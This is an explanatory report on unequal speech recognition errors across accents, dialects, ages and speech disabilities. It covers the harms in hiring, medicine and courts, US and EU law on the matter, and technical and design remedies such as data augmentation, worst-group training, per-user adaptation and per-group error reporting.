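Someone misheard by a music app loses a few seconds, but someone misheard by interview software may lose a job and never learn why. Researchers have measured many error gaps between groups of speakers, but they have rarely tracked what happened to a speaker after an error. Most claims about harm in hiring, medicine and public services are therefore inferences from error rates.

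### How a misheard word could cost someone a job

Suppose an employer asks applicants to record answers to five questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a language model scores the content of each from 1 to 5. Anyone who averages at least 3.5 gets a second interview. One applicant, asked about an angry customer, says, "I de-escalated the argument and offered a refund." The software misses the short first syllable and transcribes "de-escalated" as "escalated".

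With a correct transcript, the applicant would have scored 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4, an average of 3.8. The misheard answer gets a 2 instead of a 4, so the average falls to 3.4 and the applicant doesn't get a second interview. In a 600-word interview, one wrong word is an error rate of under 0.2%. A manager who reads the transcript sees a fluent account of bad customer service, with no sign of the error.

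This example is invented, and the best evidence suggests that such errors don't lead to large gaps between groups. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed the answers by hand and with four speech recognisers, then trained scoring models on each kind of transcript. The commercial recognisers were less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons by race, gender and whether English was the speaker's first language. But this caused no meaningful bias in the interview scores, either in the groups' averages or in how well the scores matched the ratings they were meant to predict.

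A small average effect can include serious losses for a few people. If 1 in 25 applicants in one group and 1 in 100 in another lose 0.4 points to a misheard word, the groups' averages move apart by only 0.012 points. A study of this size couldn't detect that difference, and the lost points would matter only to applicants just above the cutoff. The comparisons also left out deaf people and people with speech disorders, whose transcripts can be far worse.

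Koenig et al. (2023) make a stronger case for automated scoring in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection through the application*. HireVue, which sells interview software, hosts the study on its website. The paper reports on six projects in real organizations and concludes that software can score spoken or written answers as accurately as human judges, with little or no adverse impact (lower selection rates for some groups).

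HireVue's chief science officer told Axios that its assessments judge candidates only on "job-related competencies and skills", not on race, age or background. Even if that is true, it may not help the applicant in the example, whose score was also based only on job-related content, because the recogniser had changed that content. Systems that score the sound itself carry a further risk, since the University of Washington researchers found that models gave some accents lower scores even when they transcribed the words accurately.

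### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax. The ACLU acted for D.K., a Deaf and Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. According to its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had worked at Intuit for five tax seasons and earned a bonus every year. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager.

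Most of the assessment was about a dozen recorded video questions. D.K. asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her the interview software had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on and had to use her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received an email advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening."

According to the complaint, a recogniser probably mistranscribed D.K.'s speech, which probably lowered her score. The complaint cites a study in which several recognisers got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. With that many errors, a scoring model would have little accurate text to score, so Hickman and colleagues' reassuring result wouldn't apply.

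The weak point in her case is whether any software scored her. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." If that is true, no transcription error lowered her score, and the case depends more on the missing captions and on how people judged her answers. Intuit called the allegations meritless and said it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations.

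The complaint also alleges an earlier incident that shows more directly how misrecognition can affect someone's work. When D.K. answered customers' calls, Intuit used software to check whether staff followed their scripts. According to the complaint, the software misrecognised her speech and reported that she was leaving the script when she wasn't. Her supervisors reportedly said they couldn't fix the measurement, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chats, although customers had rated her well.

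Public Justice, a legal group that also represents D.K., lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. No ruling or settlement seems to have become public by early December 2026.

### Tests, clinics, courts and emergency calls

In 2017, the Guardian reported that an Irish vet with two degrees, a native English speaker, had failed the speaking part of a computer-scored English test that she needed to stay in Australia. She scored 74 and needed 79. Pearson, which runs the test, denied that its scoring was at fault and said that the immigration authorities had set a very high bar. Her accent may have lowered her score, but the test also graded fluency, so one result can't show whether it did.

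Axios reports that schools use speech recognition for oral reading tests. The small version of Whisper substituted or left out about 27% of the words that American first-graders spoke. A school that used it would mark many correctly read words as mistakes. Products built for children should do better, so this error rate illustrates the risk of choosing a poor recogniser, not what happens in a typical classroom.

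In medicine, there is strong evidence of recognition errors but only indirect evidence of harm to patients. Zolnoori and colleagues found more errors for Black patients in home-care visits. The best system, from Amazon, had an average word error rate of 59% and a median of 39%. Its rate was 86% for utterances of under five words and 37% for those of more than eleven, mainly because it assigned correct words to the wrong speaker. Patients often give important information in short answers, such as "No, not today" when a nurse asks whether they have taken their tablets. If the software attributes those words to the nurse, the note may be wrong about whether the patient took them.

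The study didn't track whether errors in the notes led to wrong treatment. Some hospitals have people check the notes, which should catch many errors if the checker was in the room or can replay the recording.

Courts also use speech recognition, but human court reporters make mistakes too. In 2019, Taylor Jones and colleagues played recordings of African American English to court reporters in Philadelphia. The reporters made at least one mistake in about 40% of the sentences, although their certification requires 95% accuracy. A court that is choosing between software and human reporters should therefore test both on the speech of the people who appear before it.

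The evidence is weakest for emergency and public services. There seems to be no well-documented case in which software misheard an accent and delayed an ambulance or caused someone to lose a benefit. The risk is inferred from tests with noise, distressed callers and short utterances, all common in emergency calls. Public phone lines that use voice agents could also block callers at the identity check, as the agents in the simulated retail calls often did.

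### How people respond to being misheard

The best-documented harms come from everyday assistants, because researchers have asked users about them. For *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had 30 African American users keep a video and survey diary for two weeks. 93% of them had changed how they spoke to make the technology work, and 77% felt frustrated when it failed. Most blamed the technology, but 17% blamed the way they had spoken.

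These percentages are not estimates for African Americans in general, because the researchers picked people who had already experienced errors and believed that their way of speaking caused them. The diaries are more useful as a record of the errors' consequences. One man's phone called the wrong person, and another participant's message came out with the opposite meaning, which wasted a lot of the recipient's time.

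*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed a larger group of 215 people between 2023 and 2025. Most were Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, or Native Americans in Tucson. The table shows what they said they do when a device doesn't understand them. Four of the questions went only to the 129 people outside Atlanta.

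| Response | Share of participants (%) | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 83 | 215 |
| Speak louder | 73 | 129 |
| Slow down | 71 | 129 |
| Enunciate more | 67 | 129 |
| Change the words | 60 | 129 |
| Stop using the technology | 50 | 215 |
| Imitate the assistant's voice | 27 | 215 |
| Ask someone else to do it | 22 | 215 |

The study describes the 50% as people who gave up speech recognition completely. But it included only people who said they regularly used voice technology, so many of that 50% must have stopped using a particular product or stopped only temporarily. The study also had no comparison group. People with mainstream accents repeat themselves too, and without their answers we can't tell how much of the burden comes from dialect.

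In the interviews, participants described how it felt to adjust their speech. One Gulf Coast participant puts on a "white voice" for Siri when a request is urgent. Another found that speaking slowly and deliberately worked, but compared it to talking to a foreigner. An Atlanta participant reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language." Many participants blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault.

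People also change their speech in ways they may not notice. In an experiment described in Newswise's *Machine listening*, 19 Black adults asked questions as if talking to a voice assistant, a friend, a relative or a stranger. They spoke more slowly to the imagined assistant and varied their pitch less. Slowing down can help with errors caused by speed, but not with those caused by an unfamiliar vowel.

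A randomized experiment offers better evidence that the errors themselves cause distress. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023) assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants*, Black participants in the high-error group were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and viewed the technology less favorably than those in the low-error group. White participants did not react this way. One of the researchers suggests that errors hurt more when they add to a history of racism and of being misunderstood.

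With about 27 people in each of the four conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. It may have missed a smaller reaction among white participants. It measured feelings right after the errors, so we don't know how long those feelings last.

Some people change how they speak or stop using voice tools when the tools don't understand them. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), one participant got an assistant to set a timer only after switching from an Indian accent to an American one, and another abandoned voice assistants after they repeatedly failed to understand an African accent. In *StepWrite* (2025), a study of hands-free writing, several non-native speakers stopped using Microsoft Word's voice commands because the commands misfired so often. Tools that used a language model to rewrite the dictated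 text made up for some of the recognition errors.

Removing voice features to avoid unequal errors would do the most harm to people who can't easily use a keyboard or screen, many of whom would also gain the most from better recognition. Voice control lets someone with paralysed hands write a letter and a blind person set a timer without finding a button. About 740 million adults can't read and write, according to UNESCO, and speech may be the only way they can use a chatbot. In 2018, Alisha Pradhan, Kanika Mehta and Leah Findlater analysed 346 reviews of Amazon's Echo speaker that mentioned users with disabilities, and found that many valued the independence it gave them.

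### Hiring law in the United States

Three federal laws cover most of these problems in hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers disability, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over.

No federal law lists accent as a protected trait, but federal rules define national origin discrimination to include treating people worse for having the "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group. According to Law and the Workplace's *EEOC issues enforcement guidance on national origin discrimination* (2016), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, says an employer may consider a person's accent only if the job requires effective spoken English and the accent materially interferes with the person's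 ability to communicate in it.

Courts had applied similar reasoning long before. The city of Honolulu turned down Manuel Fragante, a Filipino man, for a clerk's job because of his accent, although he had the top score on the written test. In 1989, a federal appeals court ruled against him, accepting that the job depended on speaking clearly to the public.

Software is poorly suited to this test. Open Legal Blog Archive's *EEOC issues guidance interpreting national origin discrimination* (2017) lists the evidence that an employer can use, such as documented mistakes at work or assessments from several credible people who know both the worker and the job. A recogniser's errors on an accent don't show that customers would struggle to understand it. D.K.'s customers, for example, rated her well while the software marked her down.

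Title VII also covers disparate impact, in which a tool treats everyone alike but rejects one group more often. Under a common rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. If an automated interview passes 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, the ratio is 76%. The employer would then have to show that the interview is job-related and necessary.

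Federal enforcement of this rule has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The EEOC has also withdrawn its guidance on AI and job discrimination, as HR Dive reported. But the statute still applies, so applicants can sue on their own, and employers can be liable for a tool that another company built.

The ADA gives individuals a more direct claim. A test must measure the skill it is meant to measure, not a person's impaired speech, unless speaking is the skill being tested. An employer may test how a radio presenter sounds, but should not let slurred speech lower an accountant's score on tax law. The ADA also bans tests that the employer can't justify if they screen out an individual because of a disability, so a deaf applicant doesn't need statistics about other deaf applicants to bring a claim. Employers must also provide reasonable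 accommodations, such as captions or a live interview.

Older applicants have less certain protection. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that job applicants can't use the age discrimination law to challenge a neutral practice that rejects older people more often. In 2025, however, a federal court in California let applicants over 40 pursue such a claim together against Workday, whose software screens job applications.

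Some states and cities go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. Under California's employment rules, software that analyses an applicant's tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits compare results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that works poorly for deaf applicants could pass.

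### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classes several uses of speech-language models as high-risk, including evaluating job candidates, monitoring workers' performance, deciding admission to education, assessing learning and classifying emergency calls. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that represent the people the system is meant for, state how accurate it is and allow human oversight. These rules should make it hard to sell interview software without testing it on the accents of likely applicants.

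These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an interview tool bought in 2026 for years without these protections, as long as its design stays much the same.

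The same regulation makes it easier to look for bias. Developers often need to know speakers' ethnic origin to compare error rates, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. An exception already let providers of high-risk systems use these data to find and correct bias. The regulation extends it to organizations that use those systems and to makers of other AI systems, if they strictly need the data and follow strict safeguards.

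Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. This makes it illegal in the EU for employers to use software that marks job applicants down for sounding nervous. Until the Act's high-risk duties begin, it has no specific rule against software that marks applicants down because it misheard them.

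### Voices that the law leaves out

A speaker's legal protection depends on why their voice is different, not on how badly a system understands it. The table shows the main US federal protection for job applicants.

| Speaker | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Has an accent from another country | National origin, unless the accent interferes with the job |
| Has a deaf accent, or slurred speech after a stroke | Disability |
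| Speaks African American English | Race, though the law doesn't name any dialect |
| Is 60 and has an older-sounding voice | Age, with the limits on applicants' claims |
| Is 35 and has an older-sounding voice | None, unless a disability is the cause |
| Has a regional American accent | Usually none |
| Naturally speaks fast or quietly | None, unless a disability is the cause |

It is not always clear which speakers the law protects. JD Supra reports that the EEOC defines a national origin group broadly, as people who share a language, culture, ancestry, race or other social characteristics. In 1980, a federal court in Louisiana accepted that Cajuns, descendants of French-speaking settlers, were such a group. An applicant from Boston or rural Tennessee would find it much harder to argue that they belong to one. A tool that gave lower scores to high voices might disadvantage women and so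 count as sex discrimination, but a man with a high voice would have a weaker claim.

European law has similar gaps. EU directives ban discrimination based on ethnic origin, disability and age, among other grounds, but not accent. In 2020, France's National Assembly voted 98 to 3 to ban discrimination over accents, including regional ones, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

Job discrimination laws also don't help someone whose voice assistant at home misunderstands them. A person with a strong regional accent who depends on a service that doesn't work for them may have as good a moral complaint as a speaker the law protects, but they may have no legal claim.

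Even speakers protected by law need evidence that a system misheard them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation lets job applicants request the personal data an employer holds about them, which should include any recording or transcript of their interview. American applicants usually have no such right. D.K. requested her personnel file under Colorado law in October 2024, and according to the complaint, Intuit had shared only minimal documents by March 2025.

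## Ways to reduce the differences

A successful complaint like D.K.'s could win compensation, but it wouldn't make a recogniser better at understanding deaf speakers. To do that, developers have to change the recordings a model is trained on, the model itself, the audio it receives, or what the assistant does when it may have misheard.

### Altering the training audio

Developers can edit one training recording to make several. Folkertsma, Tienkamp and colleagues (2026) describe three common edits in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer*. Time stretching changes the speed but keeps the pitch constant. Speed perturbation plays the recording faster or slower, which also changes the pitch. Vocal tract length perturbation stretches or squeezes the frequency axis of the spectrogram to imitate someone with a shorter or longer vocal tract. Programs usually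 do this by moving the centres of the mel bands, as Kim, Shin and colleagues note in *Improved Vocal Tract Length Perturbation* (2019).

A simple warp multiplies every frequency by the same factor. An adult's first formant is near 500 Hz in a neutral vowel. A factor of 1.1, about the largest that developers normally use, raises it to 550 Hz. A child with a 12 cm vocal tract has this formant at 730 Hz, and reaching that would take a factor of 1.46.

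Yeung, Fan and Alwan (2021), in *Fundamental Frequency Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation for Child Speech Recognition*, used a larger correction. It depends on the speaker's pitch, because people with high voices usually have high formants too. With every term converted to the mel scale, the correction is

new frequency = old frequency − (speaker's typical pitch − 100 Hz).

One speaker was a seven-year-old with a typical pitch of 270 Hz. That is 217 mels above 100 Hz (368 versus 151 on the mel scale), so every frequency falls by 217 mels. This would move a 730 Hz formant to about 480 Hz, close to the adult's 500 Hz. The researchers also made six extra copies of each child's recording, shifted up or down by as much as 60 mels.

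A recogniser trained only on adults had a word error rate of 59.7% on one collection of children's speech. Further training on about 7,000 of the children's sentences cut this to 6.8%, and adding the correction and the shifted copies cut it to 5.5%. On a second collection, with a narrower range of ages, the correction and copies only reduced the rate from 16.9% to 16.5%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training on real recordings of children.

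Warping helps with children's speech because a shorter vocal tract raises all the formants by a similar proportion, but it can't undo an accent. To turn a New Zealander's "desk" into an American's, software would have to raise the first formant and lower the second, which it can't do by multiplying both by the same factor.

Large models also gain less from edited audio, probably because they have already learned from people with many speeds and vocal tract lengths. Folkertsma and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) Whisper on recordings of Dutch people treated for oral cancer, and tested each version on a patient whose speech was not in its training data. Training on 2.9 hours of real speech from the other ten patients cut the error rate from 21.7% to 16.3% with the best method. Adding edited copies of the recordings changed the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

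Edited audio also can't imitate every difference in speech. According to *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026), it makes training data more varied but doesn't reproduce the coordinated error patterns of disordered speech.

### Recording more people

A few hours of real speech can help a lot, but mostly with speech from the same kind of situation. Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on two collections of child speech. One has children aged 7 to 12 telling stories from pictures, and the other has children in grades 3 to 5 talking to a science tutor. They also cloned 80 children's voices from each collection and used the cloned voices to synthesize sentences from it. The table shows word error rates (%) on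 speech from real children who weren't in the training data.

| Training speech | Hours | Storytelling | Science tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| Real storytelling | 9.5 | 8.8 | 21.7 |
| Real tutoring | 167.8 | 17.7 | 14.6 |
| Cloned storytelling | 16.6 | 16.4 | 21.0 |
| Cloned tutoring | 25.8 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| All of these | 219.7 | 8.5 | 14.8 |

Training on less than ten hours of storytelling from 116 children cut the error rate on storytelling by more than half but barely helped with tutoring. The children told stories from picture sequences, so the model probably learned the vocabulary of the stories as well as how children sound. A test with cloned voices fits this explanation. Training on cloned voices of the tutoring children reading the storytelling sentences gave a storytelling error rate of 17.7%. Training on cloned voices of the storytelling children reading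 the tutoring sentences gave 24.5%, which was worse than no training.

Training on cloned voices alone gave about 30% of the improvement that training on real recordings did, and adding cloned voices to the real storytelling recordings didn't improve results on storytelling. The model trained on clones had an error rate of 2.1% on cloned storytelling voices, so a developer who tested it only on synthetic children's voices would think the problem was almost solved.

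Synthetic accented speech is also most useful when real recordings are very scarce. Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned an older speech recogniser on Indian and Korean English. With three real recordings of Indian English, adding 500 synthetic ones cut the error rate from 19.5% to 16.8%. Once there were about eight real recordings, adding synthetic ones made the recogniser less accurate. For Korean English, this happened at about 25.

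The synthetic speech helped even when it imitated the accent poorly. Replacing sounds at random gave much of the benefit of choosing the replacements carefully, although the random version was so garbled that Whisper got 47% of the words wrong in the Indian English speech. The recogniser seems to have learned mainly to tolerate odd pronunciations.

Developers can also balance the ages in their training data by repeating recordings they already have. Ying, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR*, trained a recogniser on three collections of child speech. They then repeated the recordings of children aged 4 to 7 four times and those aged 11 to 15 twice. Error rates fell from 16.4% to 14.0% on one collection and from 24.2% to 22.0% on part of another. The rate also fell slightly, from 13.5% to 13.1%, on the collection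 with only 8- to 10-year-olds, whose recordings they hadn't repeated.

The cost of collecting speech depends mainly on how many situations the recordings have to cover. Suppose a team wants ten hours of speech in total from 120 children and pays each family $25. Each child also takes an hour of staff time, and each hour of speech takes six hours to transcribe. At $30 an hour for this work, the collection costs $8,400. Sixty such collections, to cover different ages, accents and settings, would cost about half a million dollars.

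Speakers also need to know what they are agreeing to. Goodarzi and colleagues cloned a child's voice from one clip of about four seconds, which parents who allowed a recording for research years ago may not have expected. Consent forms should mention cloning and commercial use separately and let people refuse either.

Some communities keep control of their recordings. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days through a competition between community groups. It licenses the recordings itself, so that Māori people decide who uses them and benefit from the results.

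### Where in the model to intervene

In VoiceBench, assistants with the same speech encoder responded alike to unusual voices, so Chen and colleagues suggest that later end-to-end training may add little robustness. If so, developers should improve the encoder, which would help every assistant that uses it. Training only the adapter and the language model might improve robustness little.

*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) found that speech-language models handled dialects better after training on dialect data, and better still when the encoder was also trained. The gains were especially large for dialects the models had handled badly, such as Tsugaru, from the far north of Japan's main island.

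Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues compared nine recognisers in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) and also concluded that the encoder matters most. They looked at how strongly each system compresses the sound before the language model receives it. The error rate for the worst-recognised accent was 1.8 times that for the best with Qwen3-ASR, which compresses little, and 3.3 times with a similar-sized model from IBM's Granite family, which compresses heavily. But the systems' training recordings also differed, which could explain the gap.

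One of the clearest failures in the same study probably did not come from the encoder. On Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 had a higher error rate (19.0%) than the small version (17.6%). The large version replaced fewer words with wrong ones (8.3% against 12.9%), so it probably recognised the sounds better. But it inserted far more words, often by repeating a phrase over and over. Training the encoder on more accented recordings might not fix that, but software that detects repetition could catch it. Developers should count substituted, deleted and inserted words separately for each group before they choose a remedy.

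Several newer methods aim at the encoder:

- Thai, Dhruv and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR*, added a training goal that makes the encoder's vectors for the same sentence more alike across accents. Errors on accents missing from the training data fell by up to 25 to 29%.
- *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) adjusts the vectors in the encoder's middle layers while the model is running, without retraining it. This worked far better than fine-tuning when accented recordings were scarce.

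### Giving the worst-served group more weight

Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the recordings. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) describes a dataset in which almost half of the recordings have US accents. A model trained on such data can lower its average error by improving on US accents without improving on rarer ones.

A model's loss measures how far its output is from the right text. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Worst-group training, as *CTC-DRO* (2025) defines it, instead minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

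Developers can also choose something in between. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to the encoder's early training, adds a penalty for moving far from equal weights. With a penalty of strength λ, each group's weight works out as

weight of g = exp(L(g) / λ) / Σ exp(L(h) / λ), summed over all groups h.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.5 and 1.0. With λ = 0.5, they get weights of 27% and 73%. A much larger λ gives each group about half the weight, and a very small one gives nearly all of it to the group with the higher loss.

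*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* compared these approaches on conversations in 26 English accents. Its combined method mixes ordinary and worst-group training and adds two penalties. One discourages overconfidence, and the other discourages reliance on patterns that hold only for some groups. The table shows the average word error rate across accents and the gap between the best and worst accents.

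| Training | Whisper large, average | Gap | Seamless medium, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3 | 114.0 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Ordinary | 26.7 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 50.8 |
| Worst group only | 33.3 | 37.6 | 26.8 | 38.2 |
| Combined | 24.1 | 30.8 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of Whisper's improvement. Training only for the worst-performing group made Whisper less accurate and less equal across groups than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it helped Seamless on both measures. The reason is unclear, so developers need to try both methods.

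Whisper's starting gap of 114 points means its error rate exceeded 100% for at least one accent, so it must have inserted many words. Much of the improvement may therefore come from stopping Whisper from inventing text, and other recognisers might gain less. Even the combined method didn't help Seamless with Urdu and Indian accents.

A group can also have a high loss because its recordings are noisy. Worst-group training would then focus on recordings that no model could transcribe, and the model would do worse on the other groups.

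### Adapting to one person

A developer can also adapt a model to one speaker. Folkertsma and colleagues got their best results with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. They adapted the add-on to a group, but a developer could train one for each user and load it only when that person speaks, so nobody else's results would get worse.

In 2021, Jordan Green and colleagues reported that recognisers each adapted to one person with disordered speech outperformed human listeners on short phrases. The recognisers adapted to the Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria also outperformed human listeners.

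The user has to provide the recordings, which is tiring for many people with a speech disorder. If their condition progresses, they have to record again. A bank's phone line also has no profile for someone calling for the first time, unless the caller's phone stores the profile and the bank's system accepts it.

Another option is to have a language model correct the transcript. Folkertsma and colleagues told GPT-4o that the speaker had a speech disorder and asked it to correct each sentence. The error rate fell from 16.3% to 13.2% for the fine-tuned recogniser, but only from 21.7% to 20.7% for the original one. The benefit in daily use may be smaller, because 8 of the 46 test sentences came from *The North Wind and the Sun*, a fable that probably appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data. A language model that corrects toward likely wording can also replace an unusual request with a common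 one.

### Changing the audio before the model gets it

Software could slow down a fast talker's recording before recognition. Tuttösí and colleagues tested a slower synthetic voice, which helped Whisper with the hardest words but reduced its error rate on complete sentences only from 17.1% to 16.0%. Their program generated the slow speech directly rather than stretching a recording. Stretching can't restore sounds that a hurried speaker left out, and it can push a long question past Whisper's 30-second limit.

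Raising a recording's volume helps only when the recording is clean but too quiet. In a noisy room, an assistant could instead ask the speaker to move closer to the microphone.

Accent conversion is the most disputed remedy. It changes a speaker's pronunciation while trying to keep the rest of their voice. Sanas, a US company, sells it to call centres, and in 2025 the outsourcing company Teleperformance confirmed using the software for workers in India. The same software could convert a Nigerian accent into an American one before the audio reaches a voice assistant.

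The main argument for voice conversion is that speakers can use it with systems they can't change. A job applicant can't retrain an employer's interview software, but a converted voice might avoid both the recognition errors and the lower scores that some models give certain accents. Many people already make an effort to change how they speak to machines, like the Gulf Coast participant who puts on a "white voice" for Siri.

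An accent converter has the same problem as the recogniser. To convert a New Zealander's "desk" correctly, it has to distinguish it from "disk". A developer could have used the recordings that taught the converter this distinction to train the recogniser directly. Conversion therefore makes more sense for users than for companies that control their own models.

Critics object that accent conversion erases part of who a person is. An accent can show where someone grew up and which community they belong to, and the software removes it as if it were a fault. Widespread conversion would also give companies less reason to build systems that understand everyone.

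This objection is strongest when people hear the converted voice, especially if an employer requires it. It is much weaker when only a machine receives the converted audio, because friends and colleagues still hear the speaker's own voice. Conversion seems acceptable as an option that speakers control. But an applicant who turns it on because they expect a lower score otherwise isn't choosing freely, so offering it doesn't excuse an employer from fixing the scoring.

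### Changing the conversation

Improving speech recognition takes time, but an assistant can catch more of its mistakes now by asking for confirmation whenever the recogniser's confidence is low. Suppose it mishears an important word in 14% of one group's questions and 4% of another's. If asking for confirmation catches 70% of these errors in each group, the error rates fall to 4.2% and 1.2%, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3. However, the first group has to answer more of these extra questions.

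This works only if the recogniser gives low confidence scores to its mistakes. It may write "sixteen" for "sixty" with high confidence, so an assistant should always check amounts, dates, names and medicines. It should also phrase the check so that a mistake is easy to notice. A customer might say yes to "the last sixteen days" without hearing the error, but is more likely to object to "since 19 November".

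Letting users press a button when they finish speaking prevents the assistant from mistaking a long pause for the end of their turn. Developers can already do this in OpenAI's Realtime API by turning off automatic turn detection. People who can't press a button could end with a spoken word such as "done", though this only works if the system recognises the word.

An assistant with a screen can show what it heard and let the user type a correction. This doesn't help someone who can't see or read the text, so a phone service also needs a quick way to reach a person. Neither change requires the assistant to guess the user's age or accent.

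### Reporting results by group before release

Buyers can't compare systems fairly without results for each group. The table shows Ginjala and colleagues' word error rates (%) for four speech recognisers. The figures for Black and white speakers come from Americans reading the same prompts, and the accent figures come from volunteers' recordings.

| System | White | Black | US accent | Indian accent |
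|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 19.0 |

Granite and Whisper had nearly equal average error rates across all the volunteers' recordings (10.9% and 11.0%), so the averages hide Whisper's much worse results for Indian accents. Whisper also has the smallest gap between Black and white speakers, mainly because it makes more errors on white speakers than the other models do. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each group's error rate along with the relative gaps.

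Developers' own documents usually contain less than this. OpenAI warns in Whisper's model card that error rates may be higher for some accents, races, genders and ages, but gives no figures for them. NVIDIA gives error rates by gender and age in the card for its Canary-1B recogniser. Most public results by accent or age for the leading voice assistants of late 2026 seem to come from outside researchers.

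In August 2024, OpenAI published a test of GPT-4o's voice mode that compared answers to 27 English voices from many countries with answers to three of OpenAI's preset voices. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower for the 27 voices. However, OpenAI used synthetic speech based on samples of those voices, which probably made the accents easier to understand. Readers also can't tell from the overall result for the 27 voices whether accuracy was much lower for one accent.

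Developers should also test in realistic conditions. Qwen3-ASR had the smallest accent gap on clean speech, but when the noise was 10 dB weaker than the speech, its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly for Canadian ones.

Companies also need to repeat the tests on the version that customers will use, because they often shrink a model to make it cheaper, for example by pruning, which removes parts of the network. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that even the lightest pruning tested on a small Whisper model raised the error rate from 17.9% to 28.9% for Asian speakers and from 23.3% to 32.9% for white speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate at every model size and pruning level.
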